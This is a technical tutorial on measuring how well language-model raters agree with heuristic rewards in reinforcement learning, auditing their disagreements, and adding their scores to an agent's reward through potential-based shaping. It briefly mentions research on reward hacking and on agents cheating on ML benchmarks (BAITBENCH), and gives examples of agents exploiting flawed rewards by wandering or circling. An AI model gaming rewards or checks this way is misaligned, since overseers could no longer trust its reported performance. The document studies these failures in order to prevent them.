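The trained rubrics helped somewhat. In the full system, another model checks each action the search agent proposes against the rubric and can send it back once. On SQA-CS-V2, a benchmark of scientific questions, this raised the score of an agent based on Qwen3-8B from 72.76 without rubrics to 74.80. Rubrics from an untrained model lowered the score to 72.44. When the rubric-writing model was trained on pairs of actions instead of whole rankings, the agent scored 74.04. With Qwen3-14B as the search agent,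 the full system raised the score from 72.73 to 76.05.

The reference here is the shared opinion of three language models, and a Gemini model also graded the final answers. Preferences these models share would raise both the training reward and the test results, even if people did not share them. The reward also treats all parts of the ranking alike. Swapping the two best actions lowers a rubric's reward by 0.1, the same as swapping the two worst, although only the first swap changes which action ranks first.

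## Checking agreement on the best actions with top-k overlap

An agent that learns to maximise a rater's scores ends up choosing the highest-scoring actions, so errors at the top of the ranking usually affect its behaviour more than errors at the bottom. Since rank correlation weights both alike, it helps to measure agreement on the best few actions separately.

### Overlap and its chance level

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of states in which the action with the highest score also has the highest heuristic reward. *Top-k overlap* extends this to the best $k$ actions. If $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the set of $k$ actions with the highest rewards and $\mathcal{S}_k$ the set with the highest scores,

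$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|\mathcal{R}_k \cap \mathcal{S}_k|}{k}.$$

In the example with eight actions, A has the highest reward but the rater scored B highest, so top-1 agreement is 0. The top three actions are A, B and C in both lists, so top-3 overlap is 3/3.

A rater that orders $n$ actions at random puts each of the $k$ best in its own top $k$ with probability $k/n$, so the expected overlap is also $k/n$, here 3/8 or 0.375. An average overlap of 0.6 would be well above chance for the top three of eight actions and slightly below chance (0.625) for the top five. Large values of $k$ tell us little, because the two sets have to share most of their members. The top seven of eight actions always overlap by at least 6/7. To compare results for different $k$ or $n$, one can rescale the overlap so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1:

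$$\frac{\text{overlap}_k - k/n}{1 - k/n}.$$

The *Jaccard* form divides the number of shared actions by the number of actions in either set, $|\mathcal{R}_k \cap \mathcal{S}_k| / |\mathcal{R}_k \cup \mathcal{S}_k|$. If the lists share two of their top three actions, the overlap is 0.67 and the Jaccard value is 2/4, or 0.5. The Jaccard form needs its own baseline because its chance level for the top three of eight actions is about 0.26. It is mainly useful when the two sets differ in size, as they can when each contains all actions above a threshold.

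### Ties at the cut-off

Language models often give equal scores, and a tie can straddle the cut-off. In the example, the rater gave B a 9 and both A and C an 8, so its top two are B and either A or C. The overlap with the heuristic's top two, A and B, depends on the rule for ties:

| Rule | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|
| Break ties alphabetically | 1.00 |
| Include every tied action | 0.80 |
| Average over random tie-breaks | 0.75 |

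Breaking ties alphabetically inflates the rater's overlap here because the alphabetical order of the example's labels happens to match the heuristic reward's ranking. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found a similar effect in search results. Breaking ties by document ID inflated the similarity of two rankings because tied documents then appeared in the same order in both.

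The second rule enlarges the rater's set to three actions. The overlap is then twice the number of shared items divided by the combined size of the two sets, here 4/5, a definition that Corsi and Urbano take from earlier work. For the third rule, they derive a formula of their own that avoids listing every possible order. If a group of tied actions occupies ranks $t$ to $b$ and the cut-off $k$ falls inside the group, each tied action counts as

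$$\frac{k - t + 1}{b - t + 1}$$

of a member of the top $k$. A and C occupy ranks 2 and 3, so each counts as half. The overlap is $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. If an action is in a tie at the cut-off in both lists, one multiplies its two fractions.

Tied scores are best handled the way the agent handles them. If the agent breaks ties at random, the overlap can be averaged over the possible tie-breaks. Many programs instead take the first of several equal maxima. The order in which the simulator numbers its actions then affects the agent's behaviour, so the measurement should use the same order.

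When actions tie for the highest score, top-1 agreement can measure little besides the ties. In Landesberg's test with four chatbot replies per prompt, at least two replies shared the highest score for 99% of prompts. GPT-5's top choice matched the reference's for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

### Rank-biased overlap

Top-k overlap ignores everything below the cut-off. *Rank-biased overlap*, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel proposed in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010), avoids a single cut-off by averaging the overlap over all depths $d$, with weights that shrink further down the list:

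$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\text{overlap}_d.$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. With $p = 0.5$, the overlap for the top action gets half the weight, and the overlap for the top two actions gets a quarter.

Rank-biased overlap suits long lists that are incomplete or share only some items, such as the results of two search engines. It is less suited to a handful of candidate actions, because both lists eventually contain the same items and even a random order can score high. If we count the overlap as 1 beyond the eighth place, the example scores 0.83 for $p = 0.9$, while a random order would average 0.71. For $p = 0.5$, the example scores 0.41 and a random order would average 0.25. With eight actions, it is probably clearer to report the overlap for two or three values of $k$.

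### Regret of the chosen action

None of these measures uses the size of the rewards. *Regret* is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one:

$$\text{regret} = \max_a r(a) - r(a_{\text{chosen}}).$$

Choosing B instead of A loses $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, whereas a random choice among the eight actions would lose 0.575 on average. Top-1 agreement counts the rater's choice as a complete failure, although B is nearly as good as A and Yu's raters were close to chance on such near-equal pairs. A top-1 miss can also be much more serious. In Landesberg's illustration, four replies have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Missing the first reply loses at least 0.20, while confusing the other three with each other loses at most 0.02.

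*Regret@k* is the relevant measure when someone checks a shortlist before acting. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) defines it, for choosing between trained policies, as the value of the best policy overall minus the value of the best policy in the estimated top $k$. For the eight actions, regret@3 is 0 because the rater's top three include A, the best action.

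Regret is in units of reward, so averaging it over different tasks requires rescaling, which can mislead. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates. In the example, this gives 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. If the collision penalty were −10 instead of −1, the same choice would have a normalised regret of 0.009, so the rater would look better in a more dangerous state.

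Landesberg's *recovery* compares the rater with both a random choice and a perfect one:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{value of rater's choices} - \text{value of random choices}}{\text{value of best choices} - \text{value of random choices}}.$$

Recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the scores achieve, has the same weakness. In the example, it rose from 83% to 94% with the larger penalty. It was informative on chatbot replies, where no single candidate was so extreme. There, scores with a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference had a recovery of only 21%. In Landesberg's separate test on pairs of replies, recovery was also 21% when GPT-5 scored each reply and 61% when it chose between them directly.

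### A collision in fourth place

The rater in the example ranked the collision, H, fourth. An agent that takes the highest-scored action never collides in this state. But if the top three actions are blocked, perhaps by furniture, it takes H and collides.

| Measure | Rater | Random order | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 0 | 0.125 | B is nearly as good as A |
| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 0.375 | The order within the top three, and the collision just below |
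| Top-4 overlap | 0.75 | 0.50 | How bad the wrong action is |
| Regret | 0.10 | 0.575 | What happens if B is unavailable |

Top-4 overlap would also be 0.75 if the rater had put the harmless action E in fourth place. The agent could collide even when no actions are blocked, because learning agents usually try lower-ranked actions too. If it picked each action with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, it would choose B about half the time and the collision about 7% of the time.

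Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, constructed a similar case for whole policies, in which two methods estimated how well each policy in a set would perform. Both had a rank correlation of 0.413 with true performance and a regret of 0. One method underestimated some good policies, while the other overestimated some bad ones and put them in its top three. The difference matters if an engineer tries out a method's top three policies for real.

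As a remedy, Kiyohara and colleagues divide the best shortlisted policy's gain over the existing policy by the standard deviation of the shortlisted policies' values. In the eight-action example, this standard deviation rises from 0.08 for the top three to 0.78 for the top four. However, it measures spread, so it would be zero for three equally disastrous policies.

A direct count of disasters is easier to interpret. We can list disastrous outcomes in advance, such as collisions and falls, and report how often at least one appears in the rater's top $k$. The count should include only states where a disaster is possible, since safe states would lower the rate. It also needs a fairly large sample, because even if no disaster appears in the top $k$ in 100 independent states, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

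### Why errors among high scores do the most harm

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much harm an error does at each point on the scale. They studied the training of language models, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

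where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the proxy reward, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (The agent that collides 7% of the time follows this formula with $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities.)

Zhang and colleagues assume that the original model's answers have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the proxy rearranges these values without changing their distribution. Let $g(u)$ be the true reward of answers with a proxy score of $u$. The trained model's average true reward is then

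$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du},$$

so the weight of an error grows exponentially with the score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect proxy gives an average of 0.90. If the proxy reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, the average falls by only 0.002. If it reverses the better half, the average falls by 0.305, to just under 0.60, and the original model already averages 0.50. In Zhang and colleagues' own calculations, a proxy that ordered just the best 10% of answers correctly soon came close to the best possible result as the model moved away from its starting point.

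The weight depends on the proxy's score, not on the true reward, so the worst case is an item with a high score and a very low true reward. The theory assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, but a real rater may also respond to length or style.

Their experiments also suggest this. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base using rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) that GPT-4.1 wrote and then refined by comparing two answers to the same prompt. The answers came from either a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The accuracy columns show how often the refined rubrics gave a higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 chose in new pairs, and the last two columns show how often the trained model beat Qwen3-8B.

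| Refinement | Accuracy, weaker answers | Accuracy, stronger answers | Wins, health | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from the good model | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair from the better model | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from the better model | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

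The second and third rows are the most useful to compare. The pair from the better model led to lower accuracy on weak answers and higher accuracy on strong ones, and the model trained on those rubrics won more often. (Accuracies below 50% are not necessarily worse than chance, because ties counted as wrong.) But the last row has the highest win rates without the highest accuracy on strong answers, so that accuracy cannot fully explain the win rates. GPT-4.1 also judged the contests, which may favour rubrics it wrote itself.

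*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related criticism of pairwise accuracy, which counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally harmful even though some errors do no harm in training or even help. Weighting errors by their harm usually made the measure better at predicting a language model's performance after training, but the correlation could still be weak.

The bottom of the list can also matter, because an untrained agent may have only bad options. A rater that can order only good landings doesn't help while nearly every landing is a crash, as in Yu's first runs. The top $k$ therefore has to come from what the agent can do at each stage of training.

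### Choosing k

The choice of $k$ follows from what the agent or engineer does with the scores:

| Use of the scores | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the highest-scored action | Top-1 agreement and regret |
| Some actions may be unavailable | Top-1 agreement and regret again, among the actions that remain |
| A simulator or person checks a shortlist of $m$ actions | Regret@$m$, and disasters in the top $m$ |
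| An engineer keeps the best 10% of recorded attempts for training | Share of that 10% that succeeded |
| The agent samples actions with probabilities based on the scores | Expected reward under those probabilities |

It is best to choose $k$ before looking at the results, because someone who tries every value can usually find one that makes the agreement look high. In the example, the overlap is perfect at $k = 3$ and zero at $k = 1$.

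High top-$k$ overlap is not enough, for any $k$, if the scores become the reward for every step. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that selecting or filtering attempts requires only the right order, whereas training an agent on the scores steers it toward situations where they are wrong.

### Selecting and filtering real robot attempts

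Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots doing household and similar tasks. Some evaluators were general vision-language models and others were models specialised for judging robots. The researchers compared the evaluators' scores with human-checked labels of what the robot had achieved, which are closer to the true objective than a heuristic reward is. One group of tests, which they call *proxy validity*, checks whether a high score reflects the requested result or only something that usually accompanies it, such as purposeful movement.

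| Test | Strong evaluator | Random | Weak evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-scored attempt at a task is the most complete one | 85% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 44% | 38% (TOPReward) |
| Share of the top-scored 10% of attempts that were fully completed | 100% (Robometer) | 47% | 40% (VLAC-8B) |
| Failed attempts that scored as high as a typical success | 3% (Flora-Rewarder) | about 50% | 72% (VLAC-8B) |

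The first row shows top-1 agreement over 28 tasks. The second shows a top-k test with $k$ set to a tenth of the attempts. Several other evaluators also did well on the second test, including RoboReward (93%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (87%). That test apparently ranks attempts at different tasks together, so an evaluator could do somewhat better by giving higher scores to easier tasks.

The third row shows the rate of *false credit* on 34 failed attempts. A failed attempt counted as false credit if its final score reached the median for fully completed attempts at the same task. Random scores would reach that median about half the time, so VLAC-Cut (50%), TOPReward (56%) and VLAC-8B (72%) were no better than chance at withholding credit. The sample is small, so Flora-Rewarder's 3% is a single video.

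A model can fill the top of its ranking with successes and still score some failed attempts too high. Robometer's top 10% contained only completed attempts, but 9% of the failed attempts scored at least as high as a typical success. A filter that kept half the attempts instead of a tenth might well include some of these failures. RoboReward filtered almost as well, but its score stayed the same at 73% of the moments when the robot's progress rose or fell, so it would be a poor source of rewards for individual steps.

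The failures in the false-credit test include wiping a table with an empty gripper, pressing a switch that does not flip, and putting an object in the wrong place. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion when a robot released a product into the wrong basket. Liang and colleagues selected such cases deliberately because they are uncommon in ordinary recordings, where most setbacks come from dropped objects and failed attempts. For the robot crossing a room, a comparable test case would be a quick, direct route to the far door across the wet half of the floor.

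## Deciding which side is wrong when the two disagree

A low correlation between a rater's scores and a heuristic reward can have at least four explanations. The rater may have misjudged the actions. The description may have left out something the rater needed. The heuristic reward may depend on a detail that isn't in the prompt. Or the actions may be nearly equally good, so their order is mostly chance. Only the first two are reasons to change the rater or its descriptions.

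### Sorting the disagreements by size

In the example with eight actions, the rater reversed six pairs. Two of them (A with B, and D with E) differ in reward by only 0.1. The other four differ by 1.1 to 1.5. All four involve H, the collision that the rater scored 7, so H's description is the one to read first.

Whether a gap of 0.1 means anything depends on the noise in the reward. If each action's reward-to-go is the average of $n$ simulated runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap between two actions has a standard error of

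$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and ten runs, the standard error of the gap is 0.22, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance, but a gap of 1.1 could not. Pairs with a gap below about two standard errors are best counted as ties and set aside.

This can save a lot of reading. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, the language models' choices were almost as good as the value-based rule's in the third of disagreements with the lowest stakes. In the middle and top thirds, they were worse by 62% and 75% of the gap between the best continuation and the average one.

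In that study, GPT-4o could attribute the 48 choices that lost reward only to rater error or to a catch-all category. To find other causes, an audit also needs labels such as "the description omitted something" and "the 20-step reward is misleading", which the study lacked.

### Landers that were already standing still

Grouping disagreements by outcome can reveal a cause that the size of the gap does not. Yu's raters, for example, agreed with the LunarLander reward on only 62% to 66% of pairs in which one lander "came to rest" and the other reached the time limit.

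Yu found that in 76% of those timeouts the lander was already standing on both legs at zero velocity. The lander missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. The raters' prompt described coming to rest on the pad as ideal but did not mention that the engines had to stop. Yu concludes that the raters' preferences were reasonable and that the reward understates their accuracy.

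This is probably right for many of the pairs, but two details complicate it. The prompt also asked for low fuel use, so a rater had some reason to prefer the lander whose engines had stopped. Also, Yu's first descriptions wrongly called the timeouts "still flying". If the raters were crediting these landers with having landed, that phrase should have lowered their opinion, yet correcting it did not measurably change accuracy. The raters may have relied on the listed positions and speeds instead.

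A direct test would be to add "the engines must be off at the end" to the prompt and rank the same pairs again. Agreement would rise from about 65% to nearly 100% if the unstated condition caused the disagreement, and would stay about the same if something else did.

### Adding a third reference

Sorting shows where the two sides disagree, but deciding between them takes a third reference, such as task success or human judgement. It helps to have a person judge each sampled pair twice, first from the text that the rater received and then from a recording of the episode:

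| Judgement from the rater's text | Judgement from the recording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the heuristic | Agrees with the heuristic | The rater erred |
| Agrees with the rater, or cannot tell | Agrees with the heuristic | The description omitted something |
| Agrees with the rater | Agrees with the rater | The heuristic has an unstated condition or lacks a term |
| About equal | About equal | The actions are nearly tied |

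If the text for action H says only "moves quickly towards the door", a person would also score the action highly. A better rater would not help in that case, and the text should mention the furniture instead.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, similarly audited 150 attempts at computer tasks that official checking programs had marked as failures. Two language models labelled each attempt as a genuine failure, an error by the checker, a broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people then independently labelled all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed, and 30 on which they agreed. The audit finally counted 122 genuine failures, 16 checker errors, 7 broken tasks and 5 unclear cases. The checker errors and broken tasks together made 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery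 data. Because the sample contained only attempts marked as failures, the audit could not detect undeserved passes.

Checking some cases of agreement matters because two raters can make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, two language models agreed on 93.6% of runs. A person then labelled a set of mostly difficult runs and rejected the models' shared verdict in 5 of the 23 where they agreed. The rate for ordinary runs could be much lower, since the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. A sample of disagreements is also selective, so it shows how often each side was wrong in those cases but not how accurate either is overall.

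Asking another language model gives only weak evidence about which side is wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. People make mistakes too. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person and the language-model raters disagreed on three of the 30 cases checked. In all three, the person had excused edits to comments or documents, although the written definition covered any edit to a file.

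A person's ranking can also measure the quality of the heuristic reward itself. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compute Kendall's tau-b between a person's ranking of trajectories and the ranking by return. Their driving example gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then has an expected return of

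$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4,$$

so this reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would probably leave it parked, and the reward would agree only if a crash cost more than 90 points. In a study with 11 practitioners, showing them this tau-b raised their rate of choosing reward functions that trained good policies by 41%. Computing it for the rater's scores as well, on the same trajectories, shows which of the two is closer to the person's ranking.

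### Subgoals in a NetHack puzzle

An early study, *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), shows that a rater can differ from a human reference without being wrong. It used KeyRoom, a puzzle from a simplified version of NetHack. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The researchers collected 256 single steps from a random policy, balanced so that the agent picked up the key in about a third of them, unlocked the door in another third, and did neither in the rest.

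Each prompt showed a text map from before and after a step, and the language model had to judge whether the step had achieved a subgoal. One version of the prompt listed the two subgoals, and in the other the model had to propose its own. The reference answers came from one person, who answered "yes" for 171 steps and "no" for 85. In the table, precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that matched the person's, recall is the share of the person's "yes" answers that the model also gave, and F1 combines the two. The results are for prompts with the full game screen.

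| Rater | Precision, recall, F1 with given subgoals | Precision, recall, F1 with its own subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.97, 0.50, 0.66 | 0.71, 0.96, 0.82 |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion parameters | 0.91, 0.61, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.85, 0.77 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.77, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.76, 0.74 |
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 0.67, 1.00, 0.80 | 0.67, 1.00, 0.80 |

The last row is not in the paper, but follows from the 171 and 85 steps. A rater that ignored the map and always answered "yes" would score 0.80, which makes Llama's 0.82 much less impressive. With its own subgoals, Llama answered "yes" for 231 of the 256 steps. These models are long out of date, and the study did not train an agent on their answers.

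Llama's answer was "yes" and the person's was "no" on 3 steps with the given subgoals and on 66 with Llama's own. Many of these may not be errors. In sample replies about one step, Mixtral listed "Movement" as a subgoal and Llama listed "Avoid obstacles", and both marked their subgoal as achieved because the agent had moved without hitting a wall. Both answers are correct for those subgoals, and Pignatelli and colleagues concede that comparing them with a person's subgoals "can be unfair". Gemma's reply looks like a real mistake, since it marked "Gather useful items" as achieved in the same step, while Mixtral's reply stated that the agent had collected nothing.

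A rater can apply a criterion correctly and still produce a poor reward. For example, an agent rewarded for "Movement" would earn a point for almost every step. When a rater sets its own criteria, an audit therefore has to check both whether the criteria are useful and whether the rater applied them correctly.

### When the prompt contains the heuristic

High agreement can also be misleading. Suppose the prompt for the robot includes the rule "A step closer to the door earns 1 point, and any other step earns 0." A competent rater can then reproduce the heuristic reward exactly, for a rank correlation of 1. This shows that the rater can apply a rule it has just read, but not whether it would choose the dry route over the wet one, because the rule doesn't cover wet floors.

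Leaks are often less obvious. A description may print the reward or mention that the agent "received the landing bonus". The formula may also be in the rater's training data, since the source code of popular simulators is public. Yu's raters do not seem to have been reproducing LunarLander's formula, because the formula separates landings from timeouts and their scores often did not.

One can measure the effect of a leak by removing it and scoring the same cases again. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* removed its printed rewards and searched a finished prompt for any remaining reward fields. If a rater's correlation with the heuristic fell from 0.9 to 0.4 after such an edit, most of the agreement came from the leak.

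Another option is to change the rule in the prompt, for example by awarding the point for steps *away* from the door. If the scores follow the altered rule even though the stated goal is still to reach the door, the rater is copying the rule.

Some rules belong in the language model's prompt because they are part of the true objective. If the model's scores then agree with the hand-written reward on cases those rules cover, this shows only that the model applied the rules it was given. Testing its judgement requires cases the rules don't cover.

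### Testing where the heuristic is known to be wrong

A more informative test uses pairs of actions or trajectories that the heuristic reward puts in the wrong order. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts an earlier classification of reward errors into three types, which can help in finding such pairs. For the robot they might be:

- **Misweighting:** the penalty for bumping into furniture is so small that a short route with two bumps beats a slightly longer clean one.
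- **Ontological error:** the formula measures progress as straight-line distance to the door, so walking up to the table counts as progress even though the table blocks the way.
- **Scope error:** the formula checks for wet floor only near the doors, so a route through a puddle in the middle has no penalty.

A person who knows the true objective confirms the right order for each pair. The test also needs control pairs that the heuristic orders correctly, because a rater with an unrelated dislike of short routes could otherwise do well:

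| Rater | Correct where the heuristic is wrong | Correct where the heuristic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the heuristic | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Judges by the true objective | High | High |

The prompt should not mention the planted errors. Even a small test can rule out copying, but it gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a rater gets 30 of 40 pairs right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 86%.

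*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) used a similar design for reports about computer networks. The researchers made four faulty copies of each of six sound reports. Every copy had one visible defect, such as outdated data, that the existing rules let through. Two language models judged all 30 reports three times, in random order and under neutral names. The researchers also wrote new rules for the four defects, and these classified all 30 reports correctly. A rule may be the better way to catch a defect that someone understands well enough to plant. The known-wrong cases are therefore most useful as a sample of defects nobody has thought of yet.

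Reading the heuristic's source code is a good way to find such cases. *Veritas* (2026) had a language-model agent read the code of automatic checkers, list the points where their verdicts change, and write answers to test them. The researchers counted a fault only after running one of these answers through the real checker. Of 82 tasks in one benchmark, 27 had a checker that accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. For example, the checker for an option-pricing task did not test one of the required results.

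### Whether a hand-written reward is a fair standard

One can argue that a hand-written reward is a poor standard for judging a language-model rater when the reward itself makes many errors. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 attempts at web tasks. The experts agreed with 84% of the successes marked by the official rules, but the rules identified only 56% of the real successes. GPT-4o identified 83%, though only 70% of the attempts it passed were real successes. If GPT-4o had been judged against the rules alone, many of its correct verdicts would have counted as errors.

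Newer language models can be as strict as the rules. On 292 attempts from the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that when the language models it prompted as judges reported a success, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of all real successes. The two studies gave their raters different information, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it still isn't safe to assume that a language model is more lenient than the rules.

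The usual reply is that a formula gives the same episode the same number every time, needs little enough computation to score millions of steps, and lets an engineer find the faulty line when it is wrong. It can also be very precise. In one comparison on mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *StudyBench* (2026) uses only its rule-based checker as a training reward because of this precision, even though the checker recognises just 30% of the answers accepted by either the rules or a language model. A faulty formula can also be repaired instead of discarded. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this by learning from preferences between pairs of trajectories.

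A hand-written formula can score the same answer differently when its settings change. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers. An agreement figure should therefore come with the heuristic's version and settings.

The reply is a good reason to keep the heuristic as a reference, but not to treat every disagreement with it as an error. A heuristic's reliability depends on what it measures. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, where programs check records in a business database, but 5 among 23 in WebArena, where some checks compare an agent's wording with an expected answer. For LunarLander, it makes sense to trust the reward on whether a lander crashed and to use human labels for landers that stand on the pad with their engines running.

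## Adding the scores to the learning agent's reward

Even after deciding to trust a rater's scores for training, a practitioner has to choose a formula for adding them to the reward. Depending on the formula, the same scores can speed up learning or teach an agent never to finish its task.

### Five formulas

Let $r_t$ be the existing reward at step $t$, which may be a heuristic reward or just a point for success. Let $q_t$ be the rater's score for that step, rescaled from 0 to 1. The last method in the table uses a score for each state, $\Phi(s)$, instead of each step. The example assumes $r_t = 0.2$, $q_t = 0.7$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a step that raises the state's score from 0.6 to 0.7.

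| Method | New reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | $q_t$ | 0.70 |
| Add | $r_t + \lambda q_t$ | 0.90 with $\lambda = 1$ |
| Average | $0.5\,r_t + 0.5\,q_t$ | 0.45 |
| Centre | $r_t + (q_t - 0.5)$ | 0.40 |
| Pay for changes | $r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ | 0.29 |

Replacing the reward with the scores is the only one of these options that works when no other reward exists, but it exposes the agent to all of the rater's errors. In the additive formula, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the scores. Averaging gives half the reward of adding with $\lambda = 1$, so both rank all policies identically, although some learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards.

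### Points for every step

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching the far door, which ends the episode, and the rater gives 0.7 points to any step that looks sensible. If the robot wastes twenty such steps before leaving, it collects 14 points for them, more than the 10 for reaching the door, which it can still collect afterwards.

Discounting does not solve the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a direct ten-step crossing returns about 15.8 points, while wandering until a 100-step time limit returns about 44.4. The problem comes from adding up scores that are never negative, and it can occur even when every score is accurate, since each step may deserve a 7 out of 10 on its own.

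Centring reduces the problem only if the rater's typical score is near the middle of the scale. If the rater averages 0.7, centring still leaves a reward of 0.2 per step, so a hundred wasted steps add 20 points. If it averages 0.3, each step subtracts 0.2. A robot 60 steps from the door would then lose 12 points getting there, more than the 10 it receives for arriving, and it would do better to bump into the table if a collision ends the episode.

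### Paying only for changes in score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. It treats the score of a state as a *potential*, like height on a hill. The agent earns points for climbing and pays them back when it descends:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

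$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big).$$

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope to $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. For an episode of $T$ steps with an original return of $G$, the new return is

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

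If the final state has a potential of zero, then $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent's policy does not affect the starting state, so the expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount. Optimal and nearly optimal policies therefore remain so. The robot now loses about 0.13 points, instead of earning 14, for twenty wasted steps among states with a score of 0.7.

Researchers already knew from experience that the second half of the formula was needed. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper, describes an experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned points for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. With a potential, a full circle starts and ends at the same score, so it earns nothing.

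The proof depends on several conditions, which are easy to break when the scores come from a language model:

- **The score belongs to the state.** If it depends on the action as well, the terms in the middle need not cancel. A rater that scores candidate actions has to score the resulting states instead.
- **Each state keeps one score.** A rater may give the same state 0.7 when the agent arrives and 0.5 when it leaves, and the difference then stays in the return. Storing the first answer and reusing it prevents this.
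- **The final state has a potential of zero.** Suppose the door pays 1 point, and a rater that uses a scale from 0 to 10 gives the door a 7 but a collision that ends the episode a 9. Ignoring discounting and the shared starting score, crossing brings 8 points and colliding brings 9. Setting both final scores to zero restores the door's advantage.
- **In a task without an end, the scores have a limit and $\gamma$ is below 1.** The leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then shrinks to nothing.

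*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the version for undiscounted episodes of fixed length, where the shaped return again differs from the task return only by a constant. Ng and colleagues also showed that any change to the reward that doesn't have this form, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment. The designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out.

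Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy of the existing reward, which may not be what the designer wants. If the heuristic reward has no term for wet floor, a robot that learns the optimal policy will still cross the wet half whenever that is quicker, however low the rater scores it. Shaping would have prevented the preference of Yu's rater for the left half of the pad from changing the optimal policy, but it also prevents the rater's corrections from doing so. The method therefore suits a reward that is right but sparse. A practitioner who wants the scores to supply a missing goal has to let them change the optimal policy, and then needs more confidence in them.

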